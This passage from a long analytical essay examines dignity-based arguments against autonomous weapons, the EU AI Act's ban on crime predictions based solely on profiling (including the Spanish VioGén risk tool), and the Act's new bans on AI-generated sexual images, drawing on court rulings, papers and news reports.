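Once activated, an autonomous weapon selects and attacks targets without any further human decision. Many opponents of these weapons argue that letting a machine decide to kill someone violates human dignity, even if that person is an enemy soldier whom a human could lawfully kill. They appeal to dignity because they want a ban that would hold however well the machines perform and whatever people come to think. Walzer's case against social scoring, by contrast, depends on what goods mean to a society, and those meanings can change.

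### What makes a weapon autonomous

Christof Heyns, a human rights lawyer, brought the issue before the United Nations Human Rights Council while he was the UN's expert on unlawful killings. His *Report of the Special Rapporteur on extrajudicial, summary or arbitrary executions* (Heyns, 2013) uses a definition that both the US Department of Defense and the campaign group Human Rights Watch had endorsed, in which people set an autonomous weapon's general goals and switch it on, but the weapon selects the particular target and the moment to attack. Israel's Harpy, which searches for radar transmitters and destroys them, fits this definition. A remotely piloted drone does not, because its pilot decides when to fire.

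The US Air Force divides an attack into six steps: find, fix, track, target, engage and assess. In *On banning autonomous weapon systems*, the philosopher of technology Asaro (2012) calls a weapon autonomous if it carries out the targeting or engaging step without direct human control. A system may therefore find and track people by itself, as long as a person chooses the target and decides to fire. That person also needs time, training and information, because someone who has to approve a stream of targets on a screen in a hurry may be "no better than an automaton".

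Some autonomous weapons have a human supervisor who can override them. Heyns doubts that this always gives the supervisor control, since a machine can act faster than a person can intervene.

### Dignity and the mere object

The philosophical source of the argument is Immanuel Kant's *Groundwork of the Metaphysics of Morals* (1785), which distinguishes things that have a price from beings that have dignity. If something has a price, something else of equal value can replace it. A person has no equivalent, so supplying another person, or even several, cannot make up for the loss of one. Radin made a similar point about work and feelings, but Kant was writing about the person as a whole.

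Kant concluded that people must never treat anyone merely as a means. A passenger who uses a bus driver to get to work doesn't do this, because the driver has agreed to the job and is paid for it. A kidnapper who uses a hostage to get money does, because the hostage has no say. A *dignity-based prohibition* forbids treating a person merely as an object, whatever good would come of it.

Germany has made this idea law. Article 1 of its 1949 constitution, the Basic Law, declares human dignity inviolable, and German courts take this to mean that the state may not treat a person as a mere object. Parliament can limit most other rights, including the right to life, if it has a good enough reason, but nothing can justify violating dignity.

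### The hijacked aircraft

The best-known test of the German rule arose from the attacks of 11 September 2001 and an incident in January 2003, when an armed man circled over Frankfurt in a hijacked light aircraft and threatened to crash it into the European Central Bank. He landed without hurting anyone. In 2005 the German parliament passed the Aviation Security Act, which let the armed forces shoot down an aircraft if someone meant to use it to kill people and nothing else could stop it. Six people challenged the law, arguing that they often flew and might one day be on such a plane. The Federal Constitutional Court's *Judgment of 15 February 2006* declared the shoot-down provision void.

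Suppose hijackers are flying a plane with 100 passengers towards a stadium, where a crash would kill the passengers and 10,000 other people. If the air force shoots the plane down, only the 100 passengers die. Let *p* be the probability that the hijackers mean to crash, and assume that everyone survives if they don't. Not firing would then kill an average of 10,100 × *p* people, which is more than 100 whenever *p* is above about 1%. A minister who only counted lives would therefore have to shoot down the plane even if the probability of an attack were only 2%.

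The Court refused to count in this way. The passengers are helpless, it reasoned, and cannot influence what happens to them. A state that kills them "as a means to save others" treats them as objects in its rescue operation, just as the hijackers do. The Court then rejected five arguments for shooting:

- *The passengers accept the risk when they board.* The Court called this "an entirely preposterous fiction".
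- *They are doomed anyway.* A person's dignity does not depend on how long they have left to live, and officials can rarely be sure that nobody on board will survive.
- *They have become part of the weapon.* This openly describes human beings as part of a thing.
- *They owe the community this sacrifice.* The Court left open whether such a duty could exist if an attack threatened to destroy the state itself, but the Act dealt with lesser emergencies.
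- *The state must protect the people on the ground.* It must, but only by means that the constitution allows.

The Court also stressed how little anyone on the ground would know. A pilots' association had told it that the hijackers' motives would usually remain speculation until the end. The Court thought this uncertainty made the law worse, but the ruling does not depend on it. As the stadium example shows, someone who only counts lives could be very uncertain and still choose to shoot down the plane.

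The Court ruled differently on an aircraft carrying only attackers. The attackers have chosen their actions and can end the danger at any time by turning away or landing. By using force against them, the state holds them responsible for their own decisions, which treats them as persons. The Court therefore found no violation of dignity and applied the ordinary proportionality test, which the law passed. It also had no objection to shooting down an unmanned aircraft. It still struck down the whole provision because the federal parliament had no power to authorise the use of military weapons in such an emergency.

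A critic can reply that the 10,000 people in the stadium have dignity too. The Court assumes that killing someone is worse than failing to save someone, so it holds that the state may not protect one group by killing members of another. Anyone who rejects this assumption has no reason to accept the judgment. The Court also limited its ruling to military operations outside a state of war, so it does not directly govern battlefield weapons.

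### The argument against the weapon

Shooting down the airliner would have violated the passengers' dignity even though a human minister would have given the order. The judgment is about whom the state may kill, while the objection to autonomous weapons is about who or what decides to kill.

Heyns begins by conceding a great deal. He supposes that the weapons could comply with the laws of war and would save lives overall, and asks whether it is still "inherently wrong to let autonomous machines decide who and when to kill". If it is, he writes, no other consideration can justify using them, however competent they are. Weizenbaum's objection to computer psychiatrists had the same structure. Taken together, Heyns's and Asaro's papers support the following argument:

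1. It is legitimate to kill a person only if someone has considered whether this killing is justified. Otherwise the death is arbitrary.
2. To consider this properly, it is not enough to classify the target correctly. One must also grasp what it is to take a life and accept responsibility for doing so.
3. A machine can do neither. In Heyns's words, machines lack "morality and mortality".
4. If the weapon picks its own target, no human being has considered that particular person either.
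5. The victim therefore dies without anyone having considered them as a person.

Heyns does not use the word "dignity" in the passage where he makes his case, and Asaro uses it mainly in his conclusion. Other writers, and later Heyns himself, explicitly connected the argument to dignity. Sharkey (2018), in *Autonomous weapons systems, killer robots and human dignity*, reports Heyns's later claim that such a weapon reduces its target to an object that cannot appeal to anyone's humanity. Heyns also thought that it harms the dignity of the people in whose name it kills, because they lose the chance to make a moral decision. According to *Autonomous weapon systems* (2018), a post on the International Committee of the Red Cross's blog, Heyns called the use of unmanned systems to apply force in law enforcement an "affront to human dignity". Human Rights Watch objects that the algorithms in autonomous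 weapons "reduce people to data points".

Asaro defends the need for human judgement with an example from the laws of war. Soldiers may not attack civilians, but a civilian loses this protection while taking a direct part in the fighting. Red Cross guidance sets three conditions for direct participation: the act must threaten serious enough harm, cause it directly, and be meant to help one side against the other. A villager loading boxes onto a rebel truck might be handling shells or bread, and he might be acting under threat. Asaro thinks such a case calls for the kind of interpretation a court provides, and that justice requires a human to do it. A commander may pass the decision to a subordinate, who is also responsible for it and whom the commander must oversee. Nobody can pass this authority to a machine, because a machine is not a responsible agent.

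The claim that no human being has considered the victim is the most doubtful step in the argument. A commander who sends a weapon against a tank column that scouts saw five minutes ago has thought about the crews as much as most gunners would. If the same weapon spends a week searching a province for anyone with a rifle, the commander knows almost nothing about the people it will kill. The argument is therefore much stronger against weapons that search large areas for a long time.

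The claim that machines cannot understand killing also invites a long dispute about machine minds. Sharkey, a computer scientist, doubts that machines will ever be moral agents, but others may disagree as AI improves. The argument is easier to defend if it relies on responsibility instead, because nobody can punish a weapon and a weapon has no life to lose.

The German judgment only partly supports this argument. An enemy soldier is more like a hijacker than a passenger, because he is taking part in the violence. The Court allowed the state to kill hijackers partly because they could save themselves by giving up. Heyns points out that a robot would have difficulty recognising when a soldier is surrendering or too badly wounded to fight. A soldier who cannot surrender to a weapon lacks the option that the Court relied on, but a weapon that reliably recognised surrender would restore it. The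 Court's reasoning therefore supports a duty to build weapons that hold fire when soldiers surrender, but it does not support a ban.

### Mines and artillery

Armies have long used weapons that kill without anyone considering the victim. A mine explodes under whoever steps on it, and an artillery crew may shell a hill without seeing anyone on it. If autonomous weapons violate dignity for this reason, so do mines and shells. Sharkey concludes that autonomous weapons are against human dignity in several ways but "are not unique in this respect". *Lethal autonomous weapon systems and respect for human dignity* objects more precisely that supporters of a ban have struggled to agree on any property that all autonomous weapons have, that no other weapons have, and that is always incompatible with dignity.

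Supporters of a ban can accept the comparison with mines. Asaro describes mines as precursors of autonomous weapons, and Heyns says they were banned partly because no human makes the decision to kill. The history only partly supports Heyns, because campaigners won the 1997 treaty against anti-personnel mines mainly by arguing that a mine cannot tell a soldier from a civilian. The treaty also leaves anti-vehicle mines legal, although they too can kill people without a human decision.

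Artillery differs from autonomous weapons because a gunner chooses the place and time of an attack and can consider who is likely to be there, whereas an autonomous weapon makes that choice itself. This difference supports a weaker principle than the one in the argument above. It requires a human decision about each attack but does not require anyone to consider each victim as an individual. Asaro's proposed treaty principle is close to this, since it calls for a human decision in "each and every use of force".

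Even the weaker principle has an awkward result, because a bomber crew that flattens a district satisfies it. Humans made the decision, yet they gave the people below less attention than a careful machine might give each of its targets. A defender of the principle has to say that the bombing is wrong for another reason, such as the number of civilians it kills. That is plausible, but it means that a human decision alone does rather little to protect dignity.

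### Whether dignity is too vague

The philosopher Dieter Birnbacher is the main critic of the dignity argument. Birnbacher (2016), in *Are autonomous weapons systems a threat to human dignity?*, describes dignity as an open concept that lets even fierce adversaries "speak with one voice". This makes the word useful to diplomats, but less useful for deciding what to ban. According to Sharkey, he objects to people who use "dignity" for the whole of morality, for the human species as a group, or simply to express revulsion. He would confine it to a few minimum rights of individuals:

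- not to suffer severe humiliation or public contempt
- to have some freedom of action and decision
- to receive help in severe need
- to have a minimum quality of life and relief from suffering
- not to serve merely as a means to other people's ends, without consent and at the cost or risk of severe harm

Birnbacher thinks civilians are the people whose rights an autonomous weapon would most likely violate, since soldiers know what war involves and may be able to opt out. Civilians who live under the threat of unpredictable machines could suffer such dread that it violates their dignity, as torture does. But the violation would come from the dread, not from a machine making the decision. Sharkey adds that remotely piloted drones can cause the same fear. Birnbacher's view of soldiers is less convincing for conscripts, many of whom would go to prison if they opted out.

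Rosert and Sauer (2019), in *Prohibiting Autonomous Weapons*, respond to the charge that dignity is a vague concept by pointing out that "civilian", "proportionality" and "unnecessary suffering" are vague too, and that the laws of war depend on all three. This is only a partial answer, because lawyers who argue about borderline civilians still all agree that a baby is one, but they disagree about whether autonomous weapons violate dignity even in the central case.

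The vagueness of "dignity" matters more for justifying a ban than for drafting one. The German court reached a definite result because it had a narrower rule to apply, that the state may not kill innocent people as a means of saving others. A treaty could likewise forbid weapons that attack people without a human decision on each attack, and it need not mention dignity. Governments could then agree on the rule even if they disagreed about the reason for it.

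### A weapon that spares civilians

The most serious objection is that a ban could lead to more civilian deaths. Heyns himself says that machines would not kill out of panic, revenge or prejudice, and would not rape. A frightened soldier may shoot a stranger to be safe, whereas a robot could move closer and hold its fire until someone shot at it. The roboticist Ronald Arkin has proposed an "ethical governor", software that would block any attack the laws of war forbid. Heyns notes that if such weapons worked better than soldiers, there might even be a legal duty to use them.

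Asaro replies that an accurate machine can advise a human being instead of replacing one. Suppose a system proposes 100 attacks, four of which would wrongly hit civilians. An officer has to approve each attack and cannot add any, so the officer's mistakes cannot increase the number of civilians these attacks kill. Even an officer who refused one attack in ten at random would reduce the expected number of wrongful attacks from 4 to 3.6. The military disadvantage is that this officer would also block, on average, 9.6 of the 96 lawful attacks.

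This is a good reply, and it shows that accuracy alone does not justify removing the human. But armies also want autonomy because, as Heyns mentions, machines react faster than people and can keep operating when the enemy has cut their communications. If the 9.6 missed targets include crews about to fire rockets at a town, the officer's refusals lead to civilian deaths after all. And an officer with two seconds to decide will probably approve everything without giving the victims real consideration.

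Many of these urgent cases involve no human target. The US Navy's Phalanx gun automatically shoots down incoming missiles, and destroying a missile offends nobody's dignity. The hard cases are those in which an army must attack people within seconds or beyond radio contact. There, a strict defender of dignity has to accept that some civilians will die whom an autonomous weapon might have saved. The German court accepted something similar, but it did so to keep the state from killing innocent passengers. It is much harder to defend letting civilians die so that enemy soldiers, whom a human could lawfully kill, are not killed by a machine's decision.

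Some critics deny that the weapons would be more humane in practice. *Crimes of Dispassion* argues that such claims too often rest on an abstract and overly idealised picture. It also argues that autonomous weapons dehumanise both their users and their targets, and wear down moral restraint by making killing routine. Heyns similarly argues that soldiers sometimes show mercy to people they could lawfully kill, which a machine built to meet the legal minimum would never do. These fears are reasonable, but they concern results and experience could prove them wrong, so they do not support a ban that would hold whatever the results.

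### Which argument to put first

*The Awkwardness of the Dignity Objection to Autonomous Weapons* (The Strategy Bridge, 2018) explains that the Red Cross divides the ethical and legal objections to these weapons into those that depend on the limits of the technology and those that do not. Campaigners have mostly relied on the first kind. Rosert and Sauer trace this to the campaigns against anti-personnel mines and cluster bombs, which both won treaties by showing that the weapons kill civilians indiscriminately. The groups that took up autonomous weapons after 2009 used the same message.

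Rosert and Sauer share the concern for civilians but would put dignity first. Their moral reason is that the usual message implies that autonomous weapons are acceptable as long as they kill only soldiers, who have dignity too. Their tactical reason is that better technology could make the message obsolete. Governments might also respond to it with mere restrictions, such as allowing the weapons at sea, where there are few civilians. The main arguments for a ban would fare very differently if the weapons became better than soldiers at sparing civilians:

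| Argument for a ban | Effect of better targeting |
|---|---|
| The weapons cannot tell civilians from fighters | The argument fails, and may become a reason to use them |
| Nobody is accountable for their mistakes | It still applies, but to fewer deaths |
| They make it easier to start a war | It still applies, since the attacker risks fewer soldiers |
| They kill without a human decision | It is unaffected |

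Rosert and Sauer also expect dignity to appeal to the public, whose reaction to autonomous weapons they describe as mostly visceral. They cite surveys in which 55% of Americans opposed the weapons and 71% of Germans opposed giving AI control of weapons in war. Birnbacher would take this visceral reaction as a warning, since he objects to using "dignity" as a name for a strong feeling.

Sharkey prefers to combine several kinds of argument, which is the better advice. An argument that can survive any evidence has an advantage only if it is sound, and surveys cannot show that it is. If civilian deaths were the only objection, it would be right to end a ban once the weapons had proved safer than soldiers. But Rosert and Sauer are right that campaigners who would oppose even a perfectly accurate weapon ought to say so, because otherwise they are asking governments to act on a reason that is not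 their own.

### The talks in Geneva

International law already requires some risk management. Under a 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions, a state that develops or acquires a new weapon must determine whether using it would be unlawful. Each state conducts its own review, and nobody inspects the results. A 2012 US directive requires autonomous weapons to allow "appropriate levels of human judgement", and permits some types only after senior officials approve them. Heyns welcomed the directive as a kind of moratorium. His own report cautiously called for national moratoria while governments worked out a common policy, even though he thought there might be an overriding objection to such weapons.

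The EU AI Act does not ban autonomous weapons. It exempts military systems because, according to its recitals, international law is the more suitable framework for lethal force in war. The exemption would not cover an armed police robot, but none of the Act's ten prohibited practices is about weapons.

Since 2021, the Red Cross has proposed banning autonomous weapons whose effects nobody can adequately predict, and all those that target people. It would restrict the rest, for example by limiting where and for how long they operate and by requiring human supervision. This fits the dignity argument fairly well because it separates weapons that attack people from weapons that attack missiles, but it fits less well when the target is a tank or aircraft with a crew inside.

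Governments have discussed autonomous weapons for over a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which 128 countries have ratified. Seven of them, including Brazil, Austria and Mexico, proposed opening negotiations in November 2026 on rules to prevent or limit killing by machines without human control. About 100 countries wanted legally binding rules, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed them, according to The News International's *'Killer robots': Nations agree to talks on new rules within two years* (2026). The convention works by consensus, so any country can block a decision. On 21 November the conference agreed to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028 and left open whether it would be binding, as ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) reports. Activists said that drones able to strike on their own had already been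 used in war, though not yet widely.

Supporters of a ban could also negotiate a treaty outside the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, as like-minded states did for mines and cluster bombs when talks under the convention failed to produce agreement. Such a treaty could ban autonomous weapons completely, but it would bind only the countries that joined, and the countries most likely to build the weapons would probably stay out.

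### How firm a dignity-based ban would be

If the dignity argument is right, no military or humanitarian benefit could justify lifting the ban. Heyns says this outright, and the German court took the same view of the passengers. The Red Cross proposal is less strict, since it restricts weapons aimed at objects rather than banning them, but that exception need not come from weighing benefits, because an object such as a missile has no dignity to violate.

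Under the dignity argument, better sensors, more testing or a complete record of every attack would not justify lifting the ban. These safeguards would make errors rarer and easier to trace, which answers the objections about harm to civilians and accountability. A human decision on each attack would satisfy the dignity argument, but the weapon would then no longer be autonomous. A weapon whose supervisor can only interrupt it is a borderline case, and a treaty would have to specify how much time and information the supervisor needs.

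Consent is the least practical of the three tests here, since an army cannot ask enemy soldiers for it. The German court's answer to the claim about airline passengers applies to some extent to the argument that volunteers accept whatever weapons they will face. A person who accepts a dangerous job does not thereby agree to every way of being killed in it. If the protection belongs to each soldier, two governments also have no right to give it up by agreeing to use autonomous weapons against each other's armies. Whether dignity could override a soldier's own genuine consent is a separate question, and it matters far more for uses of AI in which people can consent.

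## Predicting crime from a person's profile

Some police software uses facts such as age, address and debts to estimate how likely a person is to commit a crime. The score mostly reflects how other people with similar characteristics have behaved. Critics object that the police are treating someone as a suspect because of what others did. A related objection to autonomous weapons is that nobody considers the victim as a person before the weapon fires. The EU AI Act bans crime predictions based solely on a person's profile, but police can often avoid the ban by adding a fact about the person's own conduct.

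### What Article 5(1)(d) forbids

Article 5(1)(d) bans selling or using an AI system to assess or predict the risk that a person will commit a criminal offence, if the assessment is "based solely" on profiling the person or assessing their personality traits and characteristics. *Profiling* means automatically processing personal data to evaluate aspects of a person, such as their reliability, health or movements. The examples of characteristics in Recital 42 include nationality, place of birth, number of children, level of debt and type of car.

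The European Commission gives the example of a breach in which police predict terrorism from people's age, nationality, address, car and marital status. Another likely breach is a tool that scores children for future violence partly by the scores of their siblings and friends, after which the police register and monitor the children. The ban does not cover forecasts about places, such as a map of likely burglaries, unless the software uses an area's score to profile someone who lives there. It also does not cover forecasts about companies or minor administrative offences.

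The Article exempts systems that support a human assessment of someone's involvement in a criminal activity, provided that assessment already rests on objective and verifiable facts directly linked to the activity. For example, detectives who have found two people discussing buying weapons in dark web chat groups may use an AI system that combines the suspects' number-plate records with forecasts of where robberies are likely.

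Recital 42 says that people should be judged on their actual behaviour, not on behaviour that AI predicts from their profile, and links this to the presumption of innocence. An EU directive already protects that presumption for suspects, and the ban extends the protection to people who are not yet suspects. The link is looser than it sounds, because a risk score does not find anyone guilty. The recital's reasoning depends on a broader principle, that the state should assume people are law-abiding until their own conduct shows otherwise. Philosophers discuss this as part of the right to be treated as an individual.

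### A thousand spectators at a rodeo

The standard example comes from L. Jonathan Cohen's *The Probable and the Provable* (1977). A rodeo's organisers count 1,000 people in the seats, but only 499 paid, so the other 501 must have climbed the fence. There were no tickets, and no witness can say who paid. The organisers sue one spectator for the price of admission. A civil court normally finds for the side whose case is more likely than not, and the probability that this spectator did not pay is 50.1%. By that standard the spectator should lose, which Cohen finds manifestly unjust.

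The organisers could use the same evidence against everyone else. If admission cost €10, they would win €10,000 in court, although the gatecrashers owed only €5,010.

Counting the court's mistakes does not explain what is wrong with ruling against all 1,000 spectators, because that makes 499 mistakes, while dismissing every claim makes 501. A higher standard of proof doesn't remove the problem. *Algorithmic Decision-making, Statistical Evidence and the Rule of Law* (Chiao 2023) discusses a prison yard where 99 of 100 prisoners attack a guard and nothing shows which one held back. Each prisoner is 99% likely to be guilty, but many philosophers and lawyers would still refuse to convict any of them on that figure alone. *Statistical Evidence and the Problem of Specification* (Schauer 2021) says these two examples have long dominated the philosophical debate.

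### Causes and free choices

Thomson (1986), in *Liability and Individualized Evidence*, suspects that people want a causal connection that the evidence in such cases lacks. In her example, a taxi forces Mrs Smith off the road at night, and six in ten taxis in town belong to a company called Red Cab. If a witness says the taxi looked red, its being red would explain the testimony. The number of red taxis in town has no such link to the accident. At the rodeo, a witness who saw the spectator on the fence would supply that link.

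Chiao replies that statistics often do have a causal link to the defendant. If one of the guilty prisoners had held back, the evidence would show 98 attackers instead of 99. This is correct, but the number would be 98 whichever of them had held back, so it still does not single anyone out.

The causal account works less well for forecasts. A future crime has not left any traces yet, so the evidence has to be about its causes. Thomson accepts evidence of this kind, such as a drunken party for Red Cab's drivers on the evening of the accident. But debt can be a cause of theft, so her account might let the police count a person's debts against them, contrary to recital 42.

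A second explanation is that statistics ignore a person's agency. Pundik argues in *Predictive Evidence and Unpredictable Freedom* that criminal courts blame people only for free actions, and that free actions have no probabilities. A court that relies on crime rates in the defendant's neighbourhood presupposes that the defendant's conduct was the product of outside causes, but to reach a guilty verdict it must presuppose that the defendant was free. Pundik's earlier article, *Freedom and generalisation* (2017), calls these presuppositions contradictory.

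This explains why debt should not count, but the theory has serious drawbacks, and Pundik admits that it is counterintuitive. It implies that if someone drinks coffee so regularly that anyone could predict it, the act is not free in the sense that blame requires. Yet most people think they can predict a friend's honesty without denying that the friend chooses to be honest. The theory also concerns guilt for past acts, whereas police do not assign blame when they forecast crime.

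### The objection that all evidence is statistical

Chiao's main objection is that individual evidence depends on generalisations too. A court believes an eyewitness because people can usually recognise and remember what they saw. A judge who refuses bail after noting an arrestee's age, manner, unemployment and drug use also relies on beliefs about how such people behave. Those beliefs come from personal experience, whereas researchers may have tested the generalisations an algorithm uses.

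Refusing to use statistics can also be unjust. *Justice in epistemic gaps* considers cases, such as litigation over harmful medicines, in which one of several companies must have injured the victim but nothing shows which. If the court insists on evidence against a specific company, the victim gets nothing. Warren McCleskey, a prisoner on death row, presented statistics indicating that Georgia imposed the death penalty far more often on people who killed white victims. In 1987 the US Supreme Court rejected his claim because he could not show that any official had discriminated against him personally.

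These are good reasons to doubt that a sharp line separates statistical from individual evidence. A defender of the ban needs a version of the right that does not depend on that line.

Jorgensen, in *Algorithms and the Individual in Criminal Law*, offers such a version. She interprets the right as a claim to a fair share of the benefits and burdens of the law. The police may use statistics, but crimes by some people do not justify extra burdens on others who resemble them. She sets three conditions for using any factor to predict crime:

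- *Control*: people must be able to avoid the factor by their own choices, and not only in theory.
- *Transparency*: people must know that the police use it.
- *Burdens*: if it imposes extra burdens that people cannot avoid, the benefits to those same people must be greater.

Criminals may avoid the factors that police announce, but Jorgensen argues that this is a problem for transparency only if a factor is weakly connected to the crime. For example, if the police announce that they watch for bulk purchases of ammonium nitrate, a fertiliser that can be made into explosives, would-be bombers may stop buying it, but then they lose the material for a bomb.

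Her version is the most convincing of these accounts. It explains why an address is worse evidence than a purchase, even if both predict equally well, and why repeated police attention is unfair to a law-abiding person who cannot afford to leave a high-crime district. Dancy (2026), in *Beyond Algorithmic Equality*, likewise argues that decisions about punishment should respond to people's choices, and objects to scores that rise because of parental neglect or a relative's crimes. Sabera, in *Beyond "Fairness"*, goes further and argues that predictive punishment violates the right however fair or accurate the algorithm is.

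### What the word "solely" does

The European Parliament wanted a much wider ban. According to García Majado's *Prohibited AI Practices under the EU AI Act*, Parliament's 2023 draft did not contain the word "solely" and also covered forecasts based on a person's location or past crimes. She finds the weaker final text unsurprising because several member states already used predictive tools.

Suppose a police force ranks 10,000 residents by their age, address, debts and relatives' convictions, and sends officers to visit the top 100. The Act forbids this. The force then adds whether a witness has ever reported the person for a burglary, and 97 of the 100 people stay on the list. The ranking no longer relies solely on profiles, but those 97 people get the same visit for much the same reasons.

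The European Commission foresaw this trick. Its guidelines require any added element to be "real, substantial and meaningful", but give no way to measure this. A simple check would be to remove the added fact and count how many results change. In this example only three do, so the force is probably still breaking the law.

Adding a human reviewer should not be enough to bring a system within the exception either. The Article requires the human assessment to be already based on facts about a crime, and an officer who merely approves a profile score does not meet that requirement. But some of the Commission's own examples are more permissive. In one, software classifies a person's behaviour in a crowd as dangerous, and a human reviews this before anyone acts. In another, a judge deciding whether to detain an accused person before trial uses a tool trained on the criminal histories of people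 in similar cases and on factors such as age group, income and employment. A low income could therefore help to keep someone in jail who is still presumed innocent.

The table compares the ban with Jorgensen's control condition.

| Information | Forecast from this alone | Used alongside substantial facts about a crime | Can the person avoid it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Place of birth | Banned | Not banned by Article 5(1)(d) | No |
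| A brother's convictions | Banned | Not banned by Article 5(1)(d) | No |
| Heavy debts | Banned | Not banned by Article 5(1)(d) | Often not |
| Buying bomb-making materials | Probably allowed | Allowed | Yes |

Other laws, such as those against discrimination, may still forbid some of these uses. Within the AI Act, a police system that falls outside the ban is classed as high-risk. Its users must assign people to oversee it who are competent to question its results and who understand *automation bias*, the tendency to trust a machine too readily. Those duties do not apply until December 2027, so for now one substantial fact can move a system from an outright ban to having no high-risk duties.

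### Whether officers change the scores

The best-known European evidence on human review comes from VioGén, a system that Spanish police have used since 2007 in domestic violence cases. An officer enters the victim's answers to a series of questions, and the program rates her risk of further abuse from none to extreme. The police use the rating to decide how to protect her (Morondo Taramundi, 2025). Formally the score is about the victim, but it also forecasts what a particular man will do. VioGén starts from a reported incident, so Article 5(1)(d) probably does not forbid it.

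Officers may overrule VioGén's score, but officials say they accept it about 95% of the time (The Star, *An algorithm told police she was safe. Then her husband killed her*, 2024). Eticas' *Auditing the use of AI to assess risk. The case of Viogén* gives the same figure. Eticas, an organisation that studies the social effects of algorithms, had offered the interior ministry a free internal audit, but the ministry never took it up. Eticas (2024) therefore audited VioGén from outside by reverse engineering it, with help from a foundation that works with survivors. Of the women it interviewed, 80% reported problems with VioGén and 35% knew their score.

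The 95% figure suggests that officers defer to the software but does not prove it. Suppose the program scores 1,000 women and gets 100 of them wrong, and officers change 50 scores. If the officers are skilled, all 50 changes could correct real errors. If they change scores at random, they will alter about 5 wrong scores and spoil about 45 right ones. The acceptance rate is 95% in both cases. Researchers could test this better by giving officers some deliberately wrong scores and counting how many they catch. The criminologist Juan Jose Medina told the BBC that nobody has good answers about how the police use the tool, because the studies do not exist (BBC's *Police algorithm said Lina was at 'medium' risk. Then she was killed*).

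The scores do need checking. According to The Star, 14% of women whom the program rated at low risk later reported further harm, as did 8% of those at negligible risk. A judicial review of 98 killings of women whom the police had assessed found that the program had rated 55 of the women at negligible or low risk. If most women receive low ratings, many of the deaths will fall in that group even if the ratings are informative, so this second figure is weaker evidence against the program than it may seem. The New York Times' *Spain overhauls domestic violence system after criticism* (2025) reports that the Spanish government announced a major overhaul of VioGén in January 2025 after questions about its effectiveness.

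The Basque police use a different tool for gender-based violence, and the worry there is partly the reverse, because AlgorithmWatch's *Basque Country* finds that the tool leaves a lot of room for officers' personal opinions. *Basque Country* also points out that many such tools are questionnaires that people designed without machine learning. Some of these may not count as AI systems under the Act, in which case neither the ban nor the high-risk duties would apply.

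### Whether the ban protects the right

Article 5(1)(d) protects people about whom the police know nothing except a profile. This protection is valuable because these people have the strongest claim to be left alone. But once the police have a substantial fact about someone's conduct, they may also use the person's birthplace, debts and family to assess the risk that the person will offend. If people have a right not to bear extra burdens for things they cannot control, they should not lose it because of one suspicious act. The ban therefore protects only a small part of the right invoked in recital 42.

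A rule that fitted the right better would keep such factors out of any forecast that leads to a search, detention or a longer sentence. It could still allow them in forecasts that lead only to help. A VioGén score places no burden on a woman's former partner if it just leads officers to phone her more often, but it does if it leads a judge to restrict where he may go. But leaving out informative factors can make forecasts less accurate, so courts might release more dangerous people or detain more harmless ones. Judges would also have to ignore the same factors when they decide without software, or the rule would achieve little.

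### How easily the ban gives way

The ban on forecasts that rely only on a profile applies regardless of their benefits, even if they would prevent many murders. In practice the police lose little, because they can get most of a forecast's benefit by starting from a reported crime or a known suspect.

Verified facts about the person's conduct lift the ban, but more accurate software, tests for bias and a reviewer's approval do not. If those facts determine the result, they are more than a safeguard, because the police are then judging what the person did. If the profile still determines the result, the exception lets the police keep predicting crime from profiles despite the ban.

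The Article applies even when the person consents. People whose profiles suggest a low risk might volunteer for a forecast, but anyone who refused would then look suspicious, just as workers would if they declined emotion monitoring. The case for allowing consent is stronger when a prisoner wants a score to support an application for early release. The Commission already permits such scores without requiring consent, provided that officials base their decision on the prisoner's past offences and progress towards rehabilitation.

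## AI-made sexual images and the role of consent

The EU AI Act's two newest bans treat consent differently. One forbids AI systems that make realistic sexual images of identifiable people without their explicit consent. The other covers child sexual abuse material and applies regardless of consent. Consent also does not make emotion monitoring of employees or police forecasts about individuals lawful under the Act.

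### How the Grok scandal led to a ban

Websites and apps called *nudifiers* turn an ordinary photograph of someone into a realistic nude. They had been spreading for years and are simple enough for children to use, as Koever explains in *Wie die EU sexualisierte Deepfakes eindämmen will* (2026). The scandal that moved lawmakers involved a much better-known product, the social network X's chatbot Grok, which gained the ability to edit pictures in late December 2025. Users then made and shared an "avalanche" of sexualised fakes of women and girls on X, according to iKNOW Politics' *EU moves to regulate AI nudification but key challenges remain*. The Brussels Times' *EU ban on AI nudification tools takes effect* (2026) reports that they generated thousands of nude images, some of minors.

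Regulators quickly opened investigations into X under EU data protection law and the Digital Services Act, which governs online platforms. *Targeted and Ignored* (Shultz, Heumann and colleagues, 2026) gives three reasons why such laws had not stopped these images. The laws apply only after the harm is done, they depend on victims finding and reporting the images, and their strongest duties fall on the largest platforms, while most of the material is on small sites. X is one of the largest platforms, so the main problem there was that the images already existed when regulators stepped in.

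Shultz and colleagues also searched 200 websites for the names of all 720 members of the European Parliament (MEPs). They found that 50, including about one in six of the women, were "depicted in or associated with" deepfake pornography. Only eight of the 50, all women, appeared in manipulated images that were live on a site. Others were counted because a page showed their portrait beside a link to a nudifier, or because an old search result pointed to content that may never have existed.

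Supporters of a ban got their opportunity because the EU was already amending the AI Act to simplify it. In March 2026 the member states added a ban to their negotiating position at the last minute, after France, Spain, Germany and Slovakia threatened to block the whole package (Bertuzzi, *AI companies see sexual-deepfakes ban now added to EU countries’ position*, 2026). They reached a provisional deal with the Parliament in May (Law Society of Ireland, *EU bodies agree ban on ‘nudification’ apps*, 2026). The final text is the Digital Omnibus, officially named *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (European Union, 2026). Michael McNamara, who helped lead the Parliament's work on it, said that victims previously had to seek a remedy after discovering an image, and that the law now stops the images "at source" (Kitson, *EU ban on AI nudification apps takes effect*, 2026).

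### The text and its conditions

Point (ba) of Article 5(1) forbids selling or using an AI system that generates or manipulates realistic images, video or audio of an identifiable person's intimate parts, or of that person in sexually explicit activities. The ban applies unless the person has given "freely-given, specific, informed, unambiguous and explicit consent" to that particular generation or manipulation.

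The recitals narrow the ban further. *Realistic* refers to how credibly the material shows the person's face, voice or body, so the ban covers a convincing nude of a politician on the moon but not a crude cartoon. It doesn't cover an edit that puts a colleague in a bikini, even if it humiliates her, because the edit reveals no intimate parts. Paragraph 1b also excludes an edit that brightens an existing nude photograph without exposing more of the body.

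Point (bb) covers child sexual abuse material as a 2011 EU directive defines it. According to the recitals, this includes wholly synthetic material, which shows no real child. The only exception is a "without right" defence under national law, which can protect police who generate such material for criminal investigations, as well as testers who check whether a system complies with the ban.

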